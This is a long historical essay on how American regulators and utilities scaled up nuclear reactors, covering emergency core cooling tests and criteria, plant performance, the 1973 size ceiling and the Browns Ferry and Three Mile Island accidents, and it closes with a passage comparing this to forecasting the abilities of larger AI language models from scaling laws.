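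Edson Case, who was in charge of reactor standards, said in 1967 that engineers could extrapolate the data from existing plants to the larger ones, but he asked "how much confidence can one place in these extrapolations"?

### The semiscale tests

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four semiscale tests with emergency cooling. They heated the model core, opened a break to let the water escape, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 percent of it left through the break. In February 1971, the contractor reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

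The model differed from a power reactor in ways that made this result hard to interpret. Its core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a commercial plant. Its only loop was the one with the break, so water that could not get down the downcomer could easily escape. In a plant with four loops, water would enter the vessel from three unbroken pipes, and some of it might fall on the side away from the break, where less steam would be rising.

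A small vessel also distorts the flow of heat because it has more surface for its volume. In a model one-tenth as wide and as tall, each litre of water touches ten times as much hot metal. The metal boils more of the water, and the extra steam drives the rest away. The column of water is also shorter, so it has less weight to push against the steam.

These features could all have made the model perform worse than a real plant, but others could have made it perform better. Electrical heaters do not swell, oxidize or shatter as fuel rods can, and a 9-inch core has much less hot metal for the water to cool than a 12-foot core. The tests therefore could not show whether emergency cooling would fail in a commercial reactor.

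The tests did discredit the forecasts. The researchers had not expected the water to miss the core, and the AEC was using similar calculation methods to judge commercial plants. Olson (1972), in a data report on three semiscale tests, described the results as a basis for measuring how mature the computer programs were. A physical model too crude to imitate a power plant can still serve this purpose, because a program that represents the physics correctly should predict what happens in the model. One scientist on the tests said they were fairly sure they could flood a real core, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have". Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests* confirms that engineers afterwards lowered their assumed margins.

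The AEC replied that semiscale did not accurately represent a commercial plant. This was true, but the same objection also weakened the favourable evidence, much of which came from small or partial tests. Leeper's article shows the AEC trying to build a case from experiments that each covered part of the problem.

| Test | What engineers used | What it could check | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
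| Downcomer model | Air and water in clear plastic | How rising gas diverts falling water | Condensing and boiling steam |
| Semiscale, as rebuilt by 1973 | Electrically heated core and two loops | How the parts of the system affect one another | Nuclear fuel and flow around a wide vessel |
| FLECHT | Electrically heated rods of full length | Cooling as water rises through the core | The blowdown |
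| Power Burst Facility | Nuclear fuel up to 3 feet long | Swelling and failure of real cladding | The rest of the plant |
| LOFT | A 55 MW reactor with one full loop and one simulated loop | The whole accident with nuclear fuel | Full size |
| Commercial plants | Ordinary operating disturbances | The computer programs at full size | A loss of coolant |

Nobody could test everything at once, because a complete trial at full size would have meant breaking the main pipe of a commercial plant.

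### The interim criteria

The results reached the AEC when dozens of applications were waiting, parts of the country were short of electricity, and the Joint Committee was complaining about delays. In March 1971 Harold Price, the director of regulation, told the ACRS that his staff might not be able to testify "with reasonable assurance" that emergency cooling was adequate in several plants then under review. He gave the problem to a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a nuclear engineer and former chairman of the ACRS.

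Hanauer soon learned that the Idaho laboratory had dismantled the semiscale model to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve LOFT support researchers were about to lose their jobs. He asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?", and the fuel cladding turned out to be one such area.

Scientists at Oak Ridge had heated fuel rods and found that the cladding could swell by more than 100 percent, while industry tests had suggested a maximum of 60 percent. Manufacturers also maintained that cladding would survive below 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F.

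These two results fit together if what matters is how much of the metal has oxidized. Engineers of the period estimated this with a simple relation:

(metal oxidized)² = rate × time

where the rate rises steeply with temperature. By the Baker-Just equation, a formula then in common use, the rate at 2,500°F is about 24 times the rate at 1,950°F. Two minutes at the higher temperature therefore oxidize as much metal as 48 minutes at the lower one, which is fairly close to the 35 minutes that Oak Ridge found. A temperature limit by itself is incomplete, because cladding can also become brittle by staying somewhat cooler for longer.

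The AEC tried to keep both sets of results private while the task force worked, and at first did not tell even the Joint Committee. Two committee members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. Seaborg then wrote to the committee's chairman, John Pastore, that safety margins "may not be as large as those predicted previously". On 26 May the *Washington Post* reported the semiscale tests on its front page. Some critics demanded that the AEC shut the eleven plants then operating. Seaborg asked the White House budget office to restore money for light-water safety research. The office offered $2 million, but one of his managers thought the AEC needed $30 million to $40 million.

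The AEC announced interim criteria on 19 June, before Hanauer's group had finished its report. Every plant's owner had to show by calculation that after a large break the cladding would stay below 2,300°F, that no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam, and that it would cool before it became brittle. The calculation had to assume that all the emergency water injected during the blowdown was lost. The AEC estimated that this was only a quarter to a third of the supply, because the rest would arrive after the pressure had fallen. This requirement took account of the semiscale results, but it also relied on the water no longer bypassing the core once the blowdown ended.

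A limit on cladding temperature also limits power, because the heat stored in a fuel pellet and the decay heat after shutdown both grow with the power at which the rod has been running. In an invented example, the cooling water is at 600°F and a computer program predicts that the hottest cladding will reach 2,400°F, a rise of 1,800°F. A limit of 2,300°F allows a rise of only 1,700°F, so if the rise is proportional to power, the owner would have to cut the hottest rod's power by about 6 percent. A limit of 2,200°F would require a cut of about 11 percent. In a real core the cuts would be somewhat smaller, because cooler cladding also produces less heat by reacting with steam.

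Estimated power reductions under the interim criteria ranged from 2 percent at Indian Point 2 and at the Robinson plant in South Carolina to 7 or 8 percent at two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida. Because the limit applied to the hottest rods, some owners could avoid a cut in total power by spreading the heat more evenly, though some plants might then have to refuel more often. Utilities strongly opposed any reduction in power. The manufacturers did not find the criteria unreasonable, and Shaw, inside the AEC, thought them too strict.

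Walker argues that the AEC hurried for political reasons. Its licensing boards were meeting that month, the Joint Committee had scheduled hearings for 22 June, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor. There was also a technical case for acting, because the plants were running under older, looser requirements that would have stayed in place while the AEC waited for better tests. But the AEC set its limits before it could say how reliable the calculations behind them were.

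### The challenge and the hearings

In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to oppose the misuse of technology, published a report calling emergency cooling "likely to fail" in a large-break accident, and asked the AEC to stop issuing operating licences. The claim went further than the semiscale results allowed, for the reasons the AEC gave. The group's second report, in October, was harder to answer. It called the computer programs highly inadequate, argued that the 2,300°F limit was too high, and pointed out that the criteria assumed the core would keep its shape, which was part of what the AEC needed to prove.

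Some of the AEC's own experts had similar doubts. Members of Hanauer's task force disagreed about whether the computer programs were reliable. William Cottrell, who directed the nuclear safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff did not believe the temperature limit would keep cladding from becoming brittle under all conditions. The AEC had issued the criteria partly to reassure licensing boards, but in December the board considering an operating licence for Indian Point 2 announced that it did not have enough information to grant one.

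By then the AEC had decided to examine the question in a single national proceeding, which it opened on 30 November 1971, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), a legal journal. It hoped to settle the technical issues and stop opponents from rearguing them at every plant. It was also still adjusting the interim rule, and had proposed amendments within six months of publishing the criteria. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972) followed a review of those amendments.

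The hearings gave outsiders an unusual chance to question the government's experts. Semiscale scientists travelled from Idaho to Washington for them. In September 1972 the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of opponents of nuclear power, sent written questions to the ACRS, which had held back its letter on core melting in 1966. The committee's chairman, C. P. Siess, replied under oath the next month, and his reply is in the records at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

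Research was still going on when the staff completed its case with the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff*, dated 16 April 1973. According to the summary of Leeper's August article, computer simulations "verified by tests" gave assurance that emergency cooling would work. In the text, Leeper reported that LOFT was nearly built but had not run, and that he expected a broad range of data on both the blowdown and the reflooding of the core as early as the following spring. The verification was therefore far from complete when the AEC had to choose its final limits.

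Plants kept operating under the interim criteria in the meantime. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973), Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued the AEC for licensing twenty plants on that basis, arguing that it had failed in its duty to ensure adequate protection of the public. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975) records that a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut the plants or reduce their power, finding that the refusal was not arbitrary and did not conflict with the agency's own rules. The court did not have to decide whether the cooling systems would work.

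### The final criteria

The AEC announced its final criteria in December 1973, after two years of proceedings.

| Requirement | Interim, June 1971 | Final, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation at any one place | Cladding must cool before it becomes brittle | No more than 17% of the cladding's thickness |
| Reaction of cladding in the whole core | No more than 1% | No more than 1% |

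The 17 percent limit replaced a general instruction with a number. Hache and Chung (2001), in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, went back to the hearing records because later engineers needed to know what evidence the limits rested on. As a later NRC document explains, 17 percent oxidation is safe only below the other limit, 2,200°F, because hotter cladding becomes brittle with less oxidation. The *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* describes both numbers as proxies for the real aim, which is to keep the core in a shape that water can cool. The AEC also wrote that aim into the rule to guard against kinds of failure it had not foreseen.

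The AEC lowered the limit that the critics had called too high and set a numerical limit on brittleness, but it refused the halt in licensing they wanted. The rule also prescribed how manufacturers had to calculate the course of the accident, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, they had to add 20 percent to the standard estimate of decay heat.

Each manufacturer then had to submit its calculation method for approval. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Evaluation Models for Commission Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974) appeared almost a year after the rule, following months of separate meetings with the companies. Emergency cooling in large plants had still not been fully tested, so the plants relied on a common method of calculation, with extra margin to cover what nobody had measured.

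### What later research changed

LOFT ran its first nuclear test in December 1978, about thirteen years after the AEC first hoped to have the reactor ready. Idaho National Laboratory describes the test as a simulation of a complete pipe break, meant to show whether the theory behind the computer programs was right. Three months later, the accident at Three Mile Island turned researchers' attention to small breaks.

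The new evidence mostly supported the manufacturers on margin. In a paper on revising the rule, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff wrote that experiments had shown parts of the required calculations to be more pessimistic than the remaining uncertainty justified, or plainly unrealistic. One of several remedies they set out was to keep the limits of 2,200°F and 17 percent but let owners use realistic calculations, provided that they also estimated how far the results might be wrong. The NRC amended the rule in 1988 to allow this approach.

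The change affects how hard an owner can run a plant. In an invented example, the pessimistic method predicts 2,150°F, and a realistic one predicts 1,700°F with a possible error of 200°F. Using the realistic method gives the owner 300°F to spare under the limit instead of 50°F, so the owner may be able to raise the power. The regulator can allow this safely only if the 200°F error estimate is right, and checking it requires experiments of a kind the AEC did not have in 1971. Walker concludes that the disputed questions about emergency cooling proved answerable, given time, money and effort. The AEC had issued most of the permits for large plants before it devoted enough time, money or effort to answering them.

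Research on the cladding has been less reassuring. Hache and Chung wrote in 2001 that engineers did not yet understand well how newer alloys, or fuel that had spent a long time in a reactor, would behave after a loss of coolant. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, a later proposal to replace the limits, cited research that had found new ways for cladding to become brittle. One concern is hydrogen, which the metal absorbs in amounts that depend on the alloy and how long the fuel has been in use.

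## How the large units performed once they ran

The AEC had licensed large reactors based on calculations, and by the mid-1970s those reactors had an operating record. Utilities had bought them expecting a capacity factor of about 80 percent. Through 1976, American reactors below 800 MWe had averaged 64 percent and those above 800 MWe only 50 percent, according to figures from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff in the magazine Rain (1977).

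A gap that wide could cancel the savings that had justified large plants. A reactor that runs at 50 percent of capacity has to cost 22 percent less per kilowatt to match the construction cost per kilowatt-hour of one that runs at 64 percent. For a unit twice as large, the scaling formula of the 1960s yields that saving only if the exponent is 0.64 or lower. General Electric's early prices implied an exponent of about 0.66. So even if the company had forecast construction costs perfectly, the larger unit's lower capacity factor would have cancelled the whole saving.

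### Size, age and reactor type

Komanoff had first made his case in a 1976 study for the Council on Economic Priorities, a research group, in which he fitted statistical equations to the records of nuclear and coal plants. By his own summary, larger units had lower capacity factors, and the decline with size was steeper for reactors than for coal units. Coal units improved until they were about ten years old, but only one of the two American reactor types improved with age. Coal units that copied an earlier design ran better than other coal units, but duplicate reactors did no better than other reactors. He expected new 1,150 MWe reactors to average a capacity factor of 55 percent, and new 600 MWe coal units 70 percent.

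The electricity industry disputed his methods. Anson (1977), in *Availability Patterns in Fossil-Fired Steam Power Plants*, a report for the utilities' joint research institute, objected that the 1976 study had ignored local fuel costs and the efficiency of each unit. A plant can have a low capacity factor because it keeps breaking down, or only because its owner has cheaper power elsewhere. The objection is fair for the coal figures but matters less for reactors, because their fuel is cheap and utilities run them whenever they can.

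Age was a bigger problem for the nuclear comparison. The first units above 1,000 MWe entered service in 1973, so none had run commercially for more than about three years by the end of 1976, while many of the small reactors were well past their early troubles. For this reason, Montgomery and Quirk still considered the performance of large units unsettled in January 1978. As a hypothetical example, if reactors gained three percentage points a year early in life and the large ones were on average two years younger, age would account for six points of the fourteen-point gap, leaving eight for size and other differences between the groups.

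Economists try to make several such adjustments at once by fitting an equation such as

capacity factor = a + b × size + c × age + d × reactor type + error

The coefficient b then estimates the effect of size among reactors of the same age and type. The method works poorly when nearly all the large reactors are also young, because few pairs of reactors differ in size alone.

Joskow and Rozanski (1977), in *The effects of learning by doing on nuclear plant operating reliability*, found that reactors ran better as their operators gained experience and as a manufacturer built more plants of the same design. The rate of improvement varied by design but hardly by country. Larger reactors still had lower capacity factors. *Statistical analysis of U.S. power plant capacity factors through 1979* (Easterling, 1982), with three more years of data, likewise found that reactors improved in their first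 few years. It also found that pressurized-water reactors of 400 to 600 MWe had done better than larger ones, and better than boiling-water reactors. Krautmann and Solow (1988) found that a unit's size, age and the period in which it was built all helped predict how well it ran.

These studies make it likely that size had some effect of its own, but they show little about how size affected performance. A large reactor of 1973 also had more safety equipment and more new rules to satisfy than a small one of 1963. The NRRI (1979), a research institute for state utility regulators, concluded that the existing databases could be used to compare reactors by size, type and vintage, but not to identify the fundamental causes of outages.

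One possible cause is how quickly the manufacturers changed their designs. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson, 2022) points out that General Electric's second series of boiling-water reactors, which included Oyster Creek, was obsolete before the first of them entered commercial operation. The company had started building the next series several years earlier. About twenty engineering firms then customized the manufacturers' reactors for individual utilities, so what operators learned at one plant was of limited use at another.

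France had one manufacturer build its reactors and one utility run them. Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing*, compared France with the United States and concluded that American plants had performed considerably worse than they could have, because the industry spread its experience over several types of reactor and had relatively few sites with more than one unit. This seems to conflict with Komanoff's finding that duplicate reactors did no better, but he had only a few years of data, and a copy ordered before the original has run cannot benefit from mistakes made with the original.

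### Coal units designed by extrapolation

Coal-fired plants of the same years are a useful comparison because their manufacturers also designed by extrapolation but had no radiation rules to meet. For decades, turbine and boiler makers had raised size, pressure and temperature in small steps, with time to see how each new machine behaved. In the 1950s they began to skip steps. Consolidated Edison started the first 1,000 MWe unit in 1965 at Ravenswood, the site in Queens where it had wanted to build a reactor. By 1973, other utilities were running 1,300 MWe units.

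The historian Richard Hirsh argues that conventional power plant technology stopped improving in the late 1960s after decades of steady progress. Most utility managers did not recognize, or did not want to believe, how serious the technical problems were, and concentrated on other difficulties, usually financial.

Anson's outage records cover American units that burned coal, oil or a mixture of the two from 1970 to 1974. Availability is the share of the year a unit was able to run. The equivalent forced outage rate measures both full and partial breakdowns, counting a 20 percent loss of power for five hours as a complete loss for one hour. The table gives averages in percent for units that ran continuously.

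| Measure | 200–389 MW | 390–599 MW | 600 MW and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 82.8 | 77.2 | 73.1 |
| Equivalent forced outage rate | 10.4 | 16.0 | 22.9 |
| Forced outage rate, boiler | 4.8 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| Forced outage rate, turbine | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Forced outage rate, generator | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Capacity factor | 68 | 62 | 57 |

The last row is calculated from two of Anson's other figures, availability and the ratio of capacity factor to availability. The largest fossil units ran 11 points below the smallest, compared with a 14-point gap between large and small reactors. The comparison is rough because the size bands differ, but it suggests that radiation rules don't explain most of the gap for reactors.

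The mechanical reasons are fairly simple. The length of tubing in a boiler grows roughly in proportion to the steam it makes, and so does the risk that a tube will leak. Designers gave small turbines two low-pressure sections and the largest ones six. If each of n parts has the same chance p of failing in a month, and any failure stops the unit, then

chance of a month without a stoppage = (1 − p)ⁿ

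If each part independently has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month (an invented rate), a unit with 20 such parts gets through the month without a failure 82 percent of the time, and a unit with 60 parts does so 55 percent of the time.

Repairs also took longer on large units. Crews needed three to six days to let a big turbine cool and to unbolt its casing, and they had to put up scaffolding inside furnaces 45 metres high. The largest generators had a higher power density and needed complicated hydrogen or water cooling, and a cooling failure could wreck the machine. This problem hardly affected reactors, because nuclear plants commonly used slower generators with a lower power density, which were very reliable.

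Part of the trouble came from new technology rather than size. Some units of 200 to 389 MW had once-through boilers, in which their makers had tried out new ideas, including very high steam pressures. These units were available 75.8 percent of the time, compared with 84.4 percent for units of the same size with conventional boilers. Their availability was close to that of conventional units of 600 MW and over, which was 74.8 percent.

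The availability of the big units also rose, from 70 percent in 1970 to 74 percent in 1974, while that of the smallest group fell from 85 to 82 percent. Anson credited better design more than ageing, because the improvement was clearest among the newest units. He still advised utilities to analyse the reliability of any proposed large unit before committing to it.

### Size and the cost of construction

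Komanoff's 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation* compared the construction costs of 46 reactors completed between 1971 and 1978 with those of 116 coal units. Larger reactors were somewhat cheaper per kilowatt, other things being equal, but this saving was small compared with the rise in costs as the industry grew. He argued that regulators set stricter requirements for each reactor as the number of reactors increased, because otherwise the total risk would have risen.

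Robin Cantor and James Hewlett (1988) treated construction time as a separate step. Like the federal analysis of construction costs, they found that larger reactors took longer to build, which cancelled the saving from size. Such studies usually described a reactor by little more than its output and model, so other design differences could have caused some of the delay.

Benson had much better data, including the coolant pressure, number of cooling loops, vessel size and containment type of reactors around the world. Larger plants still took longer to build. But Japan, South Korea, China and Taiwan finished theirs much faster than expected for their size and design, so the delay is not simply a physical consequence of size. Benson suspected that strong local governments slow construction elsewhere, and estimated an effect of about eight months for a typical 1,000 MWe reactor. The effect was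 not statistically significant in the strictest test, which compared only reactors of the same model.

### The 1973 ceiling on reactor size

On 5 March 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) announced a limit on the size of new reactors. *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (1973), an AEC guide for applicants issued that May, set the limit at 3,800 MWt, or about 1,300 MWe. The AEC would keep the limit "until sufficient experience is gained" with building and running large plants.

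The AEC also wanted to reduce its workload and encourage standard designs. Plants had grown from about 600 MWe in 1965 to slightly more than 1,300 MWe in 1973. Each increase brought design changes, which the staff had to review to keep safety consistent while the number of applications grew rapidly.

A revised guide of December 1973 extended the 3,800 MWt limit to every type of reactor. The AEC would accept no application for a larger core until at least 1 January 1979, and would give two years' notice before it did. It would first review the operating history of large plants, since the first units of the 1,100 MWe class were only then starting up. Applicants also had to analyse accidents at 1.02 times the proposed power, in case the instruments read low. They could assume up to 4,100 MWt when calculating radiation doses near the site, but this did not entitle them to a licence above 3,800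 MWt.

The ceiling tied reactor size to operating experience, which the AEC had not done during the ordering boom. But it came after the jump from 200 to 1,300 MWe and was set at the top of the existing range, so it ruled out only reactors larger than any then proposed. Demand soon fell. By Montgomery and Quirk's count, utilities ordered 22 more reactors than they cancelled in 1974, but cancelled two more than they ordered in 1975 and seven more in 1976. By 1979 regulators faced little pressure to raise the limit, so we don't know whether they would have kept it if demand had continued.

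The NRC withdrew the guide in 2007, explaining in its notice, *Regulatory Guide* (2007), that it had gained substantial experience with large plants. It had already approved some new designs above 3,800 MWt and was considering increases at existing plants case by case. Each Browns Ferry unit began at about 3,300 MWt and is now licensed to run at 3,952 MWt.

An owner who wants such an increase, called a power uprate, has to show that the plant's safety analyses still hold at the higher power. The smallest uprates come from measuring power more accurately, which lets the owner use part of the 2 percent margin for instrument error. The first entry in the NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* is a 5.5 percent increase at Calvert Cliffs 1 in September 1977. By January 2022 the agency had approved 171 uprates, according to the NRC's *Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants*, which together added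 about 8,030 MWe, as much as seven or eight large reactors. Unlike the scale-up of the 1960s, these increases came after the owners had run the reactors, and were usually only a few percent at a time.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, with both completed units at Browns Ferry running at full power, a worker held a candle to the seal around a bundle of cables to check for air leaks. The draught pulled the flame into the seal, which contained flammable foam. The fire spread along the cables into the Unit 1 reactor building, burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables.

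The operators shut down both reactors, but the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems. The pump that normally supplied the control-rod drives could not replace the water as fast as decay heat boiled it away. The operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure until ordinary low-pressure pumps could feed the reactor. The water level fell to about four feet above the fuel. The fuel stayed intact and no significant radiation escaped.

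The AEC had required several independent cooling systems so that one failure would not disable them all. Two pumps that each fail once in 100 attempts will fail together once in 10,000, but only if no single event can disable both. At Browns Ferry, the cables for supposedly independent systems ran close together. The ACRS and the AEC staff had argued for years about pipe breaks, steam pressure and the strength of cladding, but a wiring fire could do the same damage to the cooling systems.

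None of this depended on the size of the reactor. A worker could have set fire to the cables of a 200 MWe plant, and a small plant of that age might have had fewer backup systems to lose. Size did affect how much time the operators had and how much pumping capacity they needed, because a larger core boils its water away faster. In a smaller plant of the early 1960s, the same small pump would have replaced a much larger share of the water boiling away.

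### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a pressurized-water reactor of about 900 MWe near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor had been in commercial service for three months. It shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because of a control-room light, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

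Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. The operators turned them down because a gauge showed a high water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling loop, and they had been trained to avoid overfilling it. The level was high because steam forming elsewhere in the loop was pushing water into the tank. About half the core melted, and some 20 tonnes of molten material ran to the bottom of the pressure vessel.

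This was a loss-of-coolant accident, but not the complete pipe break that the AEC and its critics had disputed for two years. The leak was small, and the emergency cooling worked until operators switched most of it off. President Carter's commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human errors. It also blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and the NRC's preoccupation with large breaks.

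Size explains little of this. Waiting for more operating experience might have helped, but only if somebody had used it. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, a plant of about the same size from the same manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in about twenty minutes, so the fuel was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox then urged the company to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so before the accident in Pennsylvania.

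The containment at Three Mile Island did much better than the reviewers of 1966 had feared. Hot zirconium reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which burned inside the building about ten hours into the accident. The burn raised the pressure to roughly half the building's design limit, and the building held. Some radioactive gas escaped through other parts of the plant, but the average dose to people nearby was less than that from a chest X-ray.

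This result does not refute the ACRS or the Ergen report, which had considered a core that melted with no cooling. At Three Mile Island the operators got water back into the vessel before the molten fuel could melt through it. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power and cooling at Fukushima in Japan, and the cores of three General Electric reactors of about 460 to 780 MWe melted. Their containments, of the same general type as those at Dresden 2 and Browns Ferry, leaked large amounts of radioactive material. The smallest of the three reactors was smaller than Oyster Creek, so containment could fail even at a reactor that was not especially large.

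### The record since the 1970s

American reactors took about twenty-five years to reach the capacity factor their buyers had expected. Sheehan (2016), writing for the NRC, puts the early average between the high 40s and the mid-50s in percent. The average reached 70 percent in 1991 and has been close to 90 percent since about 2000. Blake (2016), in *U.S. capacity factors*, gives a median of 90.4 percent for 2013 to 2015 and notes that reactors more than forty years old ran about as well as newer ones. The Energy Information Administration's average for 2024 was about 92 percent.

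Large size was therefore not a permanent handicap, since most of the reactors in these figures are units of 800 MWe or more that utilities ordered in the 1960s and early 1970s. The figures somewhat overstate the original fleet's performance, because owners closed several of the worst performers. Both Zion units closed permanently in the late 1990s. The Tennessee Valley Authority shut down Browns Ferry in 1985 over safety and management problems and did not restart Unit 1 until 2007.

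The improvement also came late for whoever paid for the plants. In a hypothetical example, a reactor runs at 55 percent of capacity for fifteen years and at 90 percent for the next twenty-five. Its lifetime average is 77 percent, close to the 80 percent the buyer expected. But money earned later is worth less, so at an interest rate of 7 percent the reactor is worth only as much to the buyer as one that ran steadily at 66 percent. Good performance did not always keep old plants open, either. The previous year's *U.S. capacity factors* warned that steady output might not be enough to keep some reactors in service, because natural gas had become cheap.

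### Whether the scale-up failed

The scale-up was an economic failure in its first two decades. The plants ordered in 1966 and 1967 cost at least twice what utilities had expected, the large ones ran poorly at first, and by 1975 utilities were cancelling reactors faster than they ordered them. But the engineering was sounder than that record suggests. Big coal units had similar troubles, and the reactors eventually ran better than their promoters had promised.

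The claim that this later success justified the scale-up is weaker. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better operator training, clearer control-room instruments and changes to the emergency systems, and the utilities set up their own institute to inspect plants and share what they learned. The high capacity factors were achieved by plants that their owners had changed, sometimes at great expense, so they cannot show that the AEC had good grounds for confidence in 1967.

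Capacity factors are also a poor guide to the risk of severe accidents. By the spring of 1979 American commercial reactors had run for somewhat less than 500 reactor-years, and one core had melted. The government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 had put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. If that was right, the chance of a melt by then was about 2 percent. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another. If the rate had stayed at about one in 500, the chance of going that long without one would be well under one in a thousand. Either the plants became much safer after 1979 or the industry had been very unlucky before then. The improvements that followed the accident make the first explanation more plausible.

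With a slower scale-up, utilities would have burned more coal in the meantime, which would have caused more air pollution. But the AEC could have set a size ceiling in 1966 rather than 1973, at about the size of Dresden 2, and raised it as results came in. Utilities could still have built reactors of up to 800 MWe. Judging by the record through 1976, those smaller units would have produced more electricity per kilowatt of capacity that the utilities paid for.

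## How an AI model larger than any tested before is judged

AI developers, like the utilities of 1966, commit to a larger system before anyone has run one of that size. They can forecast fairly accurately how well the new model will predict text, but less accurately what it will be able to do, so most of the evidence about its dangers arrives during training or afterwards.

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they feed it an enormous body of text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and adjust the parameters to improve its prediction of each next token. In post-training, they shape how the model uses the abilities it has gained, mostly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts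 that succeed. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in both stages. Pretraining compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

### What developers can predict before training

Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers average this over text they kept out of training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25 percent would have a loss of 1.39, and at 50 percent the loss would be 0.69.

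Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to small training runs and then extend to larger ones:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the expected loss after pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Researchers estimate E and the other constants, A, B, a and b, from the small runs.

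In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted the formula to more than 400 models, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. They estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes a hundred times as much compute and gives 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. This cuts the loss above 1.69, the part that training can reduce, by about half. These constants hold only for one training method and one kind of text, so a developer that changes either has to fit them again.

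The best-known forecast of this kind was for GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI described fitting a similar curve to models that had used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, and the forecast was very close. OpenAI also forecast how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models with up to a thousandth of the compute. It left out the fifteen hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. On another task, performance had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend.

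### Why a lower loss does not settle what a model can do

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but a regulator wants to know about particular abilities, such as breaking into a computer network. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-digit arithmetic, at which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

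Their argument is easy to follow with numbers. If an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only when all ten are right, then

chance of a correct answer = (chance of each token being right)^10

A model that gets each token right 50 percent of the time gets a ten-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per token it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent of the time. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a sudden leap in correct answers. Schaeffer's point helps forecasters, who can track per-token accuracy instead. It is less reassuring about harm, because an attack that needs ten correct steps also works only when all ten are correct.

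*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what researchers can learn from small training runs, concludes that carefully chosen metrics reduce but do not eliminate the irregularity in how abilities change as models grow. Some abilities get worse with scale, and others get worse and then recover.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a linear trend with pretraining loss in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. The usual method fails on the other 61 percent, though they may still be predictable by other means. But nobody can tell in advance which group a new and dangerous ability will fall into.

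However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks, or standard tests, rises predictably with the pretraining budget, and proposes a formula for predicting it without using the loss. The two findings may be compatible, because Lourie and colleagues pooled results from many different set-ups, and a developer that keeps its methods fixed and picks tests with predictable scores can expect a smoother curve. Popular benchmarks also measure known abilities, and existing models already score above zero on them.

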